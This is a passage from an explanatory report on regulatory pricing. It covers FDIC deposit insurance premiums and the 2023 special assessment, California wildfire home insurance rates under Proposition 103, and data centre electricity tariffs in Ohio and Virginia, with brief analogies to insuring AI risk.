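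The FDIC loses money only if the assets fall by more than about 9%. At 5% volatility, that is a fall of almost two standard deviations, which is rare, but at 10% it is less than one. Doubling the volatility makes a shortfall six times as likely and nearly three times as large, so the fair premium rises about 17-fold.

A regulator who assumed a bank's volatility was 5% when it was really 10% would charge a bank with $10 billion of deposits about $5.7 million for a guarantee worth $95 million. A mistake of one percentage point in a water company's allowed return changes its bills by only about 5%. Nobody can look up a bank's volatility, because most of its loans never trade. Share prices and past losses give some idea, but both look reassuring after a long calm. The bank can also switch to riskier loans after it has paid the premium.

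### From a flat rate to nothing

From 1935 to 1990 the FDIC charged every bank the same rate, regardless of risk. According to Pennacchi's *Deposit Insurance* (2009), the rate was one-twelfth of 1% of deposits, or about 8.3 cents per $100, and from 1950 banks usually got part of that back. By Merton's formula, 8.3 cents would have been roughly the fair price for the bank in the example at a volatility just above 5%, but less than a tenth of the fair price at 10%.

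Pennacchi attributes the flat rate largely to the government's difficulty in assessing risk, and part of that difficulty is political. Investors routinely distinguish between banks in different states, but Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without an outcry, however good its reasons.

A wave of bank failures in the 1980s emptied the fund, and in 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to charge riskier banks more. From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their examiners' ratings, which ran from 1 (strongest) to 5.

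Three years later Congress barred the FDIC from charging banks with ample capital and good ratings as long as the fund's *reserve ratio*, its balance as a share of insured deposits, was at least 1.25%. This removed most of the new system's effect. At any given time between 1996 and 2006, at least 90% of banks paid nothing, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of its history of the 2008 crisis. Over those ten years the reserve ratio fell from 1.33% to 1.21%.

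Pennacchi considers this the main flaw in the American system. The FDIC set premiums to keep its fund at a target size, but the size of the fund does not measure the value of next year's guarantee, just as a year with few fires would not justify a home insurer covering a new house for free.

Insured deposits averaged very roughly $3.4 trillion over the decade of free coverage, so an annual premium of five *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) would have raised about $17 billion before interest. That is less than a quarter of what the fund lost soon afterward.

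Stigler's theory of regulatory capture may explain the years of free deposit insurance, since banks had wanted low premiums from the start and few depositors follow the finances of an insurance fund. If so, the banks captured Congress rather than the FDIC, because Congress made the rule and the FDIC eventually persuaded it to change it.

### The fund falls below zero

A law enacted in 2006 let the FDIC charge every bank again. In 2007 the FDIC replaced its nine groups with four. In the safest and largest group, the rates of the best and worst banks differed by only two basis points. The law also gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s, and many used them instead of cash. The fund's reserve ratio rose from 1.21% to 1.22% during 2007.

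Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed. The deposit insurance fund fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, and it stayed below zero for seven quarters. The negative balance reflected $44 billion set aside for expected failures, so the FDIC still had cash, but it was on course to run out in early 2010.

Premiums had been zero when banks could easily afford them, but rose when banks were less able to pay. The FDIC raised all rates by seven basis points at the start of 2009 and collected a one-off charge of $5.5 billion that September. It based the charge on banks' balance sheets at the end of the second quarter, in which the industry as a whole lost $3.7 billion.

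To raise the remaining cash, the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance in December 2009, which brought in $45.7 billion in a single day. Accounting rules let banks spread the cost over those three years, so the payment did little immediate harm to their profits or capital. The FDIC avoided borrowing from the Treasury and never missed a payment to insured depositors.

Congress raised the minimum reserve ratio to 1.35% in 2010 and removed the cap on the fund's size. The FDIC simulated the fund's history from 1950 to 2010 and found that, with steady premiums, the fund's balance would have stayed positive only if the reserve ratio had been above 2% before each of the two crises. The FDIC has aimed for a 2% ratio ever since.

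Congress also changed the base on which premiums are charged. Banks had paid on their domestic deposits, but since April 2011 they have paid on total assets minus equity, which also includes other borrowing. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20% of the industry's assets, and their share of the premiums fell from about 30% to about 20%.

Delays continued under the new minimum. The FDIC (2020) reported that a surge in insured deposits in the first half of 2020 had pushed the ratio below 1.35% by June. It left rates unchanged because it expected deposit growth to return to normal and the ratio to recover without an increase. It raised rates by two basis points from January 2023, after a revision lag of two and a half years. Its research director, Patrick Mitchell (2022), had recommended the increase in *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*.

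### The bill for 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed that March. Most of their deposits, about $231 billion at the end of 2022, were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC normally has to handle a failure in the way that costs its fund least, which would have left those depositors with losses. Fearing runs on other banks, the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for systemic risk, and the FDIC protected all depositors.

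The law requires banks to repay the cost of such a rescue through a special assessment. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), the assessment for the 2023 failures charges each banking group 3.36 basis points a quarter on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion as of 31 December 2022. A group with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would pay on $20 billion, or $6.7 million a quarter. The assessment applied to 114 groups, and the first payment was due in June 2024, 15 months after the failures.

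The cost kept changing as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023) gives it as $16.3 billion. The FDIC estimated it at $19.2 billion in March 2024, and it was $16.7 billion by September 2025. To avoid collecting too much, the FDIC cut the eighth payment, due in March 2026, to 2.97 basis points. It will correct for any difference between what it collected and the cost once it settles a $1.71 billion lawsuit with Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company, and again when it has wound up both banks.

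The assessment works well as a way to recover money. The FDIC didn't have to forecast anything, and the banks that pay have the most uninsured deposits, so they probably gained most from the rescue. But the assessment is a weak corrective price. It is based on deposits from before the failures, so no bank can lower its bill by becoming safer. The only incentive comes from the chance that the FDIC will use a similar base next time. The two banks' shareholders lost their investment, but other banks paid for the rescue, much as British households paid for the energy suppliers that failed in 2021.

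### Did premiums follow risk?

The FDIC concedes that its premiums sometimes responded too slowly to changes in risk. From 2007 it priced large, apparently safe banks using examiners' ratings and credit-rating agencies' ratings of their debt. These ratings often failed to reflect a large bank's decline quickly enough, so in 2009 the FDIC added financial ratios, such as measures of earnings and bad loans. It also doubled the gap between the lowest and highest rates in the safest group to four basis points. By comparison, a rise in volatility from 5% to 7.5% adds 32 basis points to the premium in Merton's example.

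*Deposit Insurance is Not Fair*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, compared actual premiums with an estimate of the fairest premiums the FDIC could have charged. The average gap was more than 3 cents per $100 insured, when the average premium was less than 7 cents. The size of the gap depends on the model used to estimate the fair rate, and Mercatus is skeptical of government insurance. But a large gap is unsurprising after a decade in which most banks paid no premiums.

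A deeper criticism is that even a premium equal to each bank's expected loss would be too low, because banks fail together. Suppose there are 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and each failure costs the insurer $200 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, more than five in one year would happen less than once in a thousand years, and a modest fund could cover the losses. If instead all the banks hold similar loans and fail together once a century, the expected loss is still $200 million a year, but the insurer must pay $20 billion in a single year when they fail. Home insurers have the same problem with wildfires. Insurers of AI could have it too, since many customers rely on the same few models and one flaw could hurt them all at once.

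According to the economics site VoxEU, the fair market premium is the expected loss plus a *systematic risk premium* for losses that the insurer cannot spread. An investor would want this extra payment for bearing such a risk, and it is larger for a bank that is likely to fail in a general slump.

Leaving out the extra charge also changes which risks banks take. Suppose a bank can choose between two equally risky loans, in the sense that both are equally likely to default, but one defaults at random times and the other only in recessions. The second earns a higher market interest rate. If the premium covers only expected loss, it is the same for both, so the bank takes the second loan and keeps the extra interest. *Deposit insurance, bank regulation, and financial system risks* (Pennacchi, 2006) makes roughly this argument and finds that premiums equal to expected loss still leave banks with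 a reason to take too much of the risk they share. Every bank that takes too much of it makes a joint failure worse.

Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums*, looked for ways to add systemic risk to the premium. Regulators could estimate that risk from market prices, but those prices may already assume a government rescue. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the cost of insuring against a crash in individual bank shares with the cost of insuring against a crash in the whole financial sector. The gap quadrupled during the financial crisis, and the paper presents evidence that investors expected the government to step in if the whole sector collapsed. A regulator who based premiums on the price of sector-wide insurance would have included the discount created by that expectation.

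Premiums may soon fall again. In June 2026, with the reserve ratio back above 1.35%, the FDIC proposed cutting its basic rates by two basis points for small banks and one for large banks, according to Compliance Alliance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026). Small, established banks now pay between 5 and 32 basis points before adjustments, the Kansas City Fed reports. EconoTimes (2026) reported that rising interest rates had left banks with $486 billion of paper losses on their securities by the third quarter, the most since mid-2024. Those losses matter only if banks have to sell, and they were larger in 2023. But many banks have them, and the size of the fund does not reflect this shared exposure.

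### What premiums leave to other rules

The best reply to these criticisms is that the FDIC has never relied on premiums alone. It can refuse to insure a bank, and it examines the banks it does insure. Regulators also set minimum capital and can close a bank before its losses grow.

Under Merton's formula, the bank in the example owes 0.95% of deposits at 10% volatility. If a capital rule made its owners hold assets worth 125% of deposits instead of 110%, the fair premium would fall to about 0.05%. Frequent inspection also lowers the premium, because T can stand for the time until the next examination. If examiners checked the bank every three months and either closed it or made the owners restore assets to 110% of deposits, each quarter's guarantee would cost 0.057% of deposits, or about 0.23% over the year. A regulator who cannot estimate volatility well may do better to demand more capital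 than to keep refining the price.

The calculation assumes that examiners see the true value of the assets and act on it. In the 1980s regulators often let troubled banks stay open and the losses grew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), which is why the 1991 law required prompt action. The Cato Institute, usually a critic of government programmes, judged that the reformed system had worked reasonably well in its first ten years, but those were mostly good years for banks. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski take a longer view in *Deposit Insurance: Theories and Facts* and conclude that regulation of insured banks has generally not been very effective, and that insurance has more often raised systemic risk than lowered it.

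Charging the surviving firms after a failure avoids the need to forecast, but it can encourage carelessness. The Congressional Research Service points out that large depositors now have less reason to watch their banks, since they may expect another rescue. Charging afterwards also works only if the survivors can pay. The FDIC was able to charge 114 banking groups for the 2023 rescues, and US nuclear operators likewise share the cost of a large accident. The most advanced AI models have so few developers that a disaster at one could leave the others short of money too.

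## Home insurance rates and wildfire in California

Home insurers in California need a public official's approval for their prices. Unlike the FDIC, which stays in the market even when its premiums are too low, they are private companies that can leave. As wildfire losses grew, many of them stopped selling new policies.

### What Proposition 103 requires

Californians voted for Proposition 103 in November 1988, when the main complaint was the price of car insurance. Harvey Rosenfield, whose group is now called Consumer Watchdog, wrote it. According to the California Senate's *Proposition 103 Fact Sheet* (2023), insurers had to cut their rates by 20%, and they now need the state insurance commissioner's approval before they charge a new rate for car or home insurance. The commissioner may not approve a rate that is "excessive, inadequate, unfairly discriminatory", so a rate too low to cover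 claims is also illegal.

The governor used to appoint California's insurance commissioner, but voters now elect one every four years. Most states appoint theirs (Sumagaysay, 2026, *What California's insurance commissioner does*). Members of the public can challenge a rate as *intervenors*, and the insurer pays their fees if they contribute substantially. They can also insist on a public hearing for an increase of more than about 7%.

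The rules also required an insurer to base its statewide charge for wildfire on its average yearly losses over the past 20 years, according to *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, a study critical of Prop 103 from the International Center for Law & Economics. The insurer could not include in that charge the cost of *reinsurance*, the insurance that insurers buy against their own largest losses.

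### How a 20-year average falls behind

Suppose the expected wildfire loss on a typical home is $100 in the first year and rises by $20 every year. By year 20 it is $480, and the 20-year average is $290. In year 21 the expected loss is $500, so an insurer that charges the average loses $210 on each home. The average also rises by $20 a year, so it always lags the current risk by ten and a half years, and slow approval adds to that delay.

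A 20-year average can also mislead when the risk is constant. Suppose a neighbourhood has a 2% chance each year of a fire that costs $5,000 per home. The expected loss is $100 a year. There is a two-thirds chance of no such fire in a given 20 years, which would make the average zero. One fire raises the average to $250, where it stays until that year drops out of the calculation.

California's home insurers made a combined underwriting profit of $10 billion from 1991 to 2016, then lost $20 billion over 2017 and 2018.

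### Slow approvals and a widening gap

Under Proposition 103, a new rate takes effect automatically if the commissioner does not act within a set time, usually 60 days. In practice, the department asks insurers to waive the deadline and then requests 30-day extensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State regulators will fast-track reviews of rate hikes sought by home insurers* (2024). An insurer that refuses gets a formal hearing, which can take even longer. Wawanesa, a car insurer, refused to waive the deadline for a December 2021 filing and waited 15 months.

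Home insurance filings in California took an average of 157 days from 2013 to 2019 and 293 days from 2020 to 2022. By 2024 the average was 321 days, the longest of any state, according to Insurance Research Council figures published by Business Wire. The countrywide average for 2019 to 2023 was 62 days in Milliman's *Understanding rate filing average days to approval* (2024). Intervenors, whom insurers often blame, can't be the whole cause, because state regulators reported an average of 256 days for filings without any, according to Insurance Business' *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*.

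The rate increases that insurers eventually received were also smaller than their own analyses supported. If an analysis supports a 40% increase and the commissioner approves 15%, the gap is 25 percentage points. *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* reports that the gap for California home insurance averaged 18 points from 2013 to 2018 and 30 points from 2019 to 2022.

Insurers caused part of that gap themselves, because many asked for 6.9% to avoid a hearing even when their figures supported more. Their figures were also based on past losses, so if the risk was rising, the gap between approved rates and the true expected loss was probably wider.

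### Insurers leave, and the last resort grows

Unlike a water company, which has to keep supplying its customers under a low price control, an insurer with a low rate can stop taking new customers or refuse to renew existing policies. In 2019 California's home insurers declined to renew 235,520 policies, 31% more than the year before. Allstate stopped writing new home policies in 2022, and State Farm, the largest home insurer, followed in May 2023. By that September, companies with 63% of the market had announced that they would stop or limit new business. Some insurers have responded to AI risks in a similar way, by excluding them from policies.

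Homeowners who cannot find ordinary cover can turn to the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort that the state requires private insurers to run together. It usually costs more and covers less. Its share of the home market rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 3.0% in 2021. It grew 39% in the year to September 2025 and had 668,609 policies by the end of December, according to PIA Western Alliance's *California — FAIR Plan Growth & Two Insurers Raise Homeowners Rates* (2026).

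The FAIR Plan's growth was partly self-reinforcing. Private insurers share the plan's losses, so a larger plan exposes each of them to a larger bill after a disaster and gives them another reason to leave the state. Regulators must also approve the plan's rates. Mark Sektnan of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, argued in Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California’s Climate Insurance Crisis* (2026) that the plan could not shrink while it charged less than the private market.

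### Higher prices in return for more policies

In September 2023 the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, announced the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, which the department completed in December 2024. Insurers may now use *catastrophe models*, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible fires and estimate the losses from each. They may also include reinsurance costs. In return, they have to sell more policies in areas where cover is scarce. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, lists three ways to comply:

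- reach 85% of the insurer's statewide market share in high-risk areas, so that a company with 10% of the state's homes covers at least 8.5% of the homes there
- increase its policies in those areas by 5%
- grow by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan

The department approved the first two filings, from Mercury and CSAA, in December 2025. CSAA's new rate took effect on 1 March 2026, almost three years after State Farm stopped selling new policies and more than eight years after the fires of 2017.

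The new rates may still not follow the models closely. The California Department of Insurance (2026) listed nine insurance groups' approved or requested increases in May, and five were exactly 6.9%. Companies insuring different homes are unlikely to have all reached that figure by modelling fires. The hearing threshold seems to influence prices as much as it did before. The FAIR Plan used catastrophe models for the first time in its request for an average increase of 36%, and got 29%.

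By September 2026, Consumer Watchdog had counted 12,189 new policies that insurers had promised, fewer than 2% of the number in the FAIR Plan, and $571 million in rate increases that they had requested or secured. The California Department of Insurance called this count "incomplete and premature" but had not yet published its own. In August it said that 11 home insurance groups had committed to stay and grow (California Department of Insurance, *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%*, 2026).

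The FAIR Plan's own figures are better evidence of a change, since they count policies that exist:

| Period | Net change in FAIR Plan policies |
|---|---|
| Each quarter, 2024 to September 2025 | +35,000 to +50,000 |
| October–December 2025 | about +20,000 |
| January–March 2026 | about +16,000 |
| April–June 2026 | +12,305 |
| October 2026 alone (homes) | −4,951 |

The FAIR Plan's residential enrollment fell in October, the first monthly fall on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The department partly credited its reforms. However, the plan's 29% rate increase took effect on 15 October and may have led some customers to seek other coverage. Allstate and Liberty Mutual were still waiting for approval of their filings in early December.

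### State Farm's emergency request

In January 2025, a month after the department completed its reforms, two fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in and around Los Angeles. State Farm General, which insures about a million homeowners in California, already had a pending application for a 30% increase. On 3 February it asked for an immediate interim increase of 22%. After a three-day hearing, Lara approved 17% in May, to start on 1 June. *California's Approval of Interim Rate Relief for State Farm* (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2025), published by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, reports that no insurer had obtained interim relief under Proposition 103 before.

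Under the order's conditions, State Farm's parent company had to provide $400 million through a *surplus note*, a loan that counts towards an insurer's capital, and State Farm could not begin any new mass non-renewals in 2025 (the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara adopts judge’s ruling on State Farm emergency rates* (2025)).

State Farm, the department and Consumer Watchdog settled the original case in March 2026. Lara approved the settlement on 23 July, about two years after State Farm filed. The figures come from the California Department of Insurance's *Order Adopting Proposed Decision Approving Stipulation, Additional Agreement and Order* (2026).

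| Type of policy | Requested in 2024 | Interim rate | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | +30% | +17% | +17% |
| Renters | +41.8% (with condominiums) | +15% | +15.65% |
| Condominium owners | +41.8% (with renters) | +15% | +5.8% |
| Rental dwellings | +38% | +38% | +32.8% |

Where the interim rate was too high, State Farm must refund the difference with 10% interest. A condominium owner whose premium had been $1,000 paid $1,150 under the interim rate and should have paid $1,058, so the refund is $92 plus interest. The refund requirement allowed the commissioner to act in under four months without making customers pay for a mistake.

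It is less clear that the 17% increase reflected the risk to people's homes. The parties justified it under a rule that allows higher premiums when an insurer's finances are weak. The judge found that State Farm General had faced a genuine risk of insolvency without its parent's money. Part of the increase was therefore meant to rebuild the insurer's capital, much as the FDIC raised premiums after its fund had run down.

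The FAIR Plan also needed money after the fires and collected $1 billion from its member companies. Lara let them pass some of this on to their customers through a temporary fee, which had a median of $28 a year for homeowners. Consumer Watchdog sued and lost in June 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara defeats attempt to undermine California insurance market* (2026).

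### Models that outsiders cannot check

Some of the longest arguments in State Farm's case were about what confidential company information the other side could see or make public. Catastrophe models raise the same problem. Anyone with an insurer's loss records could check a 20-year average, but each model belongs to a private firm with a commercial reason to keep its workings secret. Consumer groups worry that insurers could use an opaque model to justify almost any increase.

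An insurer has an information advantage over the regulator even if it does not fully understand the wildfire model, because it sees the results first. If it can choose among several models, it has a reason to submit the one that supports the highest rate. Competition weakens this incentive, but only where other insurers are willing to sell policies.

Experience is a poor check on a model of rare fires. Suppose one model gives a street a 1% chance of burning each year and another gives it 0.5%. For a $600,000 home that burns down completely, the expected yearly loss is $6,000 under the first model and $3,000 under the second. Yet the chance of 20 years without a fire is 82% under the first and 90% under the second. Twenty quiet years would barely help a regulator to choose between them. (A model of AI accidents would be even harder to test, since it would have fewer past losses to work from.)

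The department spent about six months reviewing the first wildfire models, with some public participation, and cleared products from Verisk, Karen Clark and Company, and Moody's. It is also funding a public model, which it was still setting up in January 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Natural Catastrophe Resiliency Study Information and Recommendations* (2026). Outsiders could see a public model's assumptions, and the department could use large differences between its results and a private model's to decide what to question, though the public model could be as wrong as the private one.

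### Did low rates drive insurers out?

Critics of Proposition 103 say it caused the damage by holding rates below cost, which they call *rate suppression*. The long approval times and the 30-point gap support this view, as does State Farm's decision to stop selling new home policies across the whole state, including places with little fire risk. Fear of fire alone would not explain that decision, although a shortage of capital might.

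Defenders reply that prior approval saved policyholders money. In 2020 the average home premium in California was $1,285, slightly below the national average of $1,319, although only Hawaii had higher median home prices. Consumer advocates also credit the law with saving drivers $154 billion between 1989 and 2015, while the critics calculate that it cost drivers nearly $25 billion. Both estimates are for car insurance, so they are of little use in judging how the law handled wildfire risk.

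Homeowners in other states may have paid for some of the savings on home insurance. *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* quotes research by Sangmin Oh, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, who found that rates in strictly regulated states had not kept up with losses. In lightly regulated states, rates rose after local losses and after losses in strictly regulated states. Insurers seem to have recovered part of the shortfall from customers whose regulators were less able to object.

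Insurers also pulled back outside California. The department says catastrophe losses have reduced insurance options nationwide, and Business Wire reports that last-resort plans grew from 2.4% of the home market in 2019 to 3.9% in 2024. These national figures don't show how lightly regulated states fared. Lightly regulated "surplus lines" insurers, which can take on homes that ordinary insurers refuse, grew most in states that require prior approval. Rising losses would probably have pushed some insurers out of the riskiest areas under any rules, but California's rules seem to have made the retreat larger.

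Pressure from voters, rather than capture by the industry, seems to explain why rates were too low for years, as with water bills in England. Since 2023 insurers have also applied pressure, and their threat to stay out of the market helped them obtain rules they had long wanted. In 2026 the department also tightened the standards for paying intervenors. Consumer Watchdog (2025) had warned that this change would replace due process with "unchecked executive discretion", though it has a stake because it receives such payments.

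The bargain may not last. In November 2026 voters elected Jane Kim, who had promised to take on the insurance industry, to replace Lara in January. She plans to review the reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She also wants a compulsory public programme for wildfire cover, which would need the support of the legislature and the governor. *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (Ding, 2026) describes a public fund of $3 billion to $6 billion. By comparison, survivors of the Los Angeles fires had received $22.4 billion by November 2025. Insurers could no longer respond to a low wildfire premium by leaving, but the public programme would bear the losses.

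## Electricity tariffs for data centres in the United States

State utility commissions already set a price for one of the costs that AI imposes on others. A large data centre can draw 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 80,000 American homes, and the commission decides which customers pay for the wires and power plants that serve it. Unlike a home insurer in California, an electric utility has to keep serving its area, and it recovers its costs from its customers. If a data centre pays less than the cost of serving it, other customers pay the difference.

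### Dividing a utility's costs

A commission sets electricity prices in a *rate case*, which resembles a trial. The utility files a request, the commission's staff and other parties question the utility's witnesses, and the commissioners decide how much revenue it may collect, using much the same building blocks as IPART. They divide that revenue among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. Each class's share of meter costs depends on its number of customers, its share of fuel costs on the energy it uses, and its share of the cost of wires and power plants mostly on its *demand*, the power it draws when the system is busiest.

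The parties argue most about this last group of costs. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW, while a town's households draw 100 MW at the peak but 40 MW on average. If the commission divides $100 million of costs by peak demand, the data centre and the households each pay $50 million. If it divides them by energy used, the data centre pays $71 million. Dividing by peak demand makes sense because the peak determines how much equipment a utility needs, but there is also a case for dividing by energy used, since plants that run all year usually cost more to build than plants that run for a few hours.

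A new customer can raise or lower everyone else's rate. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and its customers have a combined peak of 1,000 MW, so each megawatt costs $100,000. A data centre then reserves 250 MW, and the utility upgrades the grid to serve it. The table shows the new yearly cost per megawatt if all customers pay the same rate.

| Yearly cost of the upgrades | Data centre uses 250 MW | Data centre uses 125 MW | Data centre never arrives |
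|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $88,000 | $97,800 | $110,000 |
| $50 million | $120,000 | $133,300 | $150,000 |

If the grid upgrades for a new data centre are cheap, everyone's rate falls because the data centre helps to pay for existing wires. Expensive upgrades raise the rate even if the data centre uses all the power it reserved. If the data centre never arrives, the other customers pay for *stranded assets*, equipment that nobody uses but that the utility still charges for.

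Power plants affect bills differently. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds *capacity auctions*, in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. Every winning plant in an area normally gets the same price, so extra demand from one group of buyers can raise costs for everyone. The price for most of the region was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024. It rose to $269.92 for the following year and to $333.44, the maximum allowed, for the year from June 2027. A household that draws three kilowatts when demand peaks accounts for about $32 of capacity costs a year at the lowest price and $365 at the highest.

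Much of that increase goes to the owners of existing plants, who receive more for the same equipment. For a household, the burden is the same as if the money had paid for an idle substation. But a corrective price should count the two differently, because an idle substation wastes steel and labour, while a high capacity price mostly moves money from buyers to sellers and may attract new plants.

### Why a utility may prefer the expensive option

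Utilities have their own reason to welcome large customers, since serving them can justify investment on which the utility earns a return. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a firm will use too much capital if the regulator allows it a higher return than its investors require.

Suppose a utility's investors would accept a return of 7% a year and the commission allows 9%. Building a $100 million power line would then earn them $2 million a year more than the minimum they would accept. If $20 million of sensors and software would let the existing lines carry the same power, that investment would earn them only $400,000 a year above the minimum. The utility therefore prefers the line, although it costs customers five times as much.

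The argument holds only if the allowed return is higher than investors require. Statistical tests in the 1970s gave mixed results, but more recent work gives the argument some support. Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* that American commissions had been slow to lower allowed returns as the cost of capital fell, and that utilities with more generous returns invested more.

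Data centres probably strengthen utilities' incentive to build. Their owners want power quickly and can often pay well for it, so the utility and its new customer may both favour building. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission, has proposed a partial remedy. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests that the grid operator PJM should always consider alternatives to traditional upgrades and explain why when it rejects them. PJM would not have to choose the cheaper option, and the remedy relies partly on information from utilities that profit from the more expensive one.

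### Ohio's minimum charge

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023 because it did not have enough transmission capacity for them. On 14 May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff. By October the commission had two rival settlements before it, one backed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group, and the other by AEP, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate (PUCO, 2025). The commissioners heard evidence in December and January. On 9 July 2025 they voted 5–0 for the settlement AEP backed and told the company to end its moratorium.

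The case took almost 14 months. Some commenters told FERC that a large facility takes only one to two years to build, so a developer could have finished one before the commission decided what it should be charged.

The tariff covers new data centres above 25 MW and existing ones that expand by more than that. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* adds that mobile data centres are covered from 1 MW. The law firm Vorys describes the main terms:

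- The monthly minimum is up to 85% of the capacity a customer reserved, compared with 65% before.
- A customer can take up to four years to reach its full load, and must then stay for at least eight more.
- A customer without strong credit ratings and ample cash must provide more collateral.

A customer that leaves early, after an initial period, owes three years of minimum charges.

AEP's announcements describe the minimum as 85% of the energy a customer signs up for, but the charge is based on capacity, the most power a site may draw. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW but needs only 50 MW when its four-year ramp ends, and the charge for using the grid is $8,000 per MW a month.

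| Rule | Capacity billed | Monthly grid charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for use | 50 MW | $400,000 |
| Previous minimum of 65% | 65 MW | $520,000 |
| New minimum of 85% | 85 MW | $680,000 |

(The site also pays for its electricity, which the table leaves out.)

Over eight years, the new rule costs this site about $27 million more than paying only for use. If the site had reserved 60 MW instead, its minimum would have been $408,000 a month. The exit fee for the 100 MW contract is about $24.5 million. A developer that reserves capacity in five places but plans to build only one data centre could therefore owe large sums in the other four.

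Somewhat like Baron and Myerson's menu of contracts, the minimum charge gives a developer a reason to reveal its true plans. But a site that has reserved 100 MW pays the same grid charge whether its peak is 50 MW or 85 MW, so the charge gives it no reason to use less on a hot afternoon when the grid is short of power.

### What happened to the queue

Requests to AEP Ohio for data centre connections fell from more than 30,000 MW before the decision to about 13,000 MW once the tariff was in force.

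Many of the missing projects were probably speculative, since a developer could previously hold a place in several queues at little cost. Some may have been real projects that moved to a state with easier terms, but the total doesn't separate the two. Either way, AEP no longer has to plan for them, which reduces the risk of stranded assets for its customers.

Forecasts elsewhere have been just as unstable. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, recently told PJM to expect 11,000 MW of extra demand by 2040, more than twice its forecast a year earlier. Forecasts have also been cut. PJM has been planning a special purchase of generating capacity for data centres, with an initial target of 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility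 risks*, Utility Dive, 2026). If PJM had bought the full amount at once, somebody would have had to pay for about 6,200 MW that the new forecasts no longer justify.

### Who benefits from the Ohio tariff

In *Data Center Costs*, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, explained that it often opposes AEP but had joined the utility this time to protect households and small businesses. However, the head of the office, Maureen Willis, said her office was also investigating AEP's next rate case, in which the utility's infrastructure investment had nearly doubled in five years.

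The manufacturers who unsuccessfully opposed the tariff thought it favoured the utility. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP told investors that the minimum charges were raising its revenue. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". Higher revenue for AEP is compatible with protecting households, because the minimum charge is meant to give AEP a steady income from data centres. The new costs would arise if guaranteed income encouraged AEP to build too much, as Averch and Johnson would predict. The commission's control over what AEP may build and which costs it may recover therefore matters as much as the minimum charge.

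The tariff also leaves some costs uncovered. Grid equipment can last 40 years, and if a utility recovers the equipment's cost evenly over that time, 70% remains unpaid when a 12-year contract ends. The state's Supreme Court has also upheld a charge on all customers' bills that helps pay for AEP's transmission (Court News Ohio, *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*).

A grid tariff also cannot undo a rise in the capacity price. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. That increase came largely from PJM's capacity auction. The Ohio commission has since dealt with a related problem, the cost of the power that AEP buys for customers who have not chosen a supplier. Under its order, the cost of buying this power for data centres does not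 affect other customers on the same default rate.

### A separate class in Virginia

Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its State Corporation Commission created a new rate class for the largest customers of Dominion Energy Virginia in November 2025, about eight months after the utility filed its rate case. The rules take effect in January 2027.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
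|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centres, mostly above 25 MW | Any customer of 25 MW or more with steady, heavy use |
| Minimum charge for wires | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% |
| Minimum charge for power plants | None | 60% |
| Length of contract | Up to 4 years of growth, then at least 8 years | 14 years |

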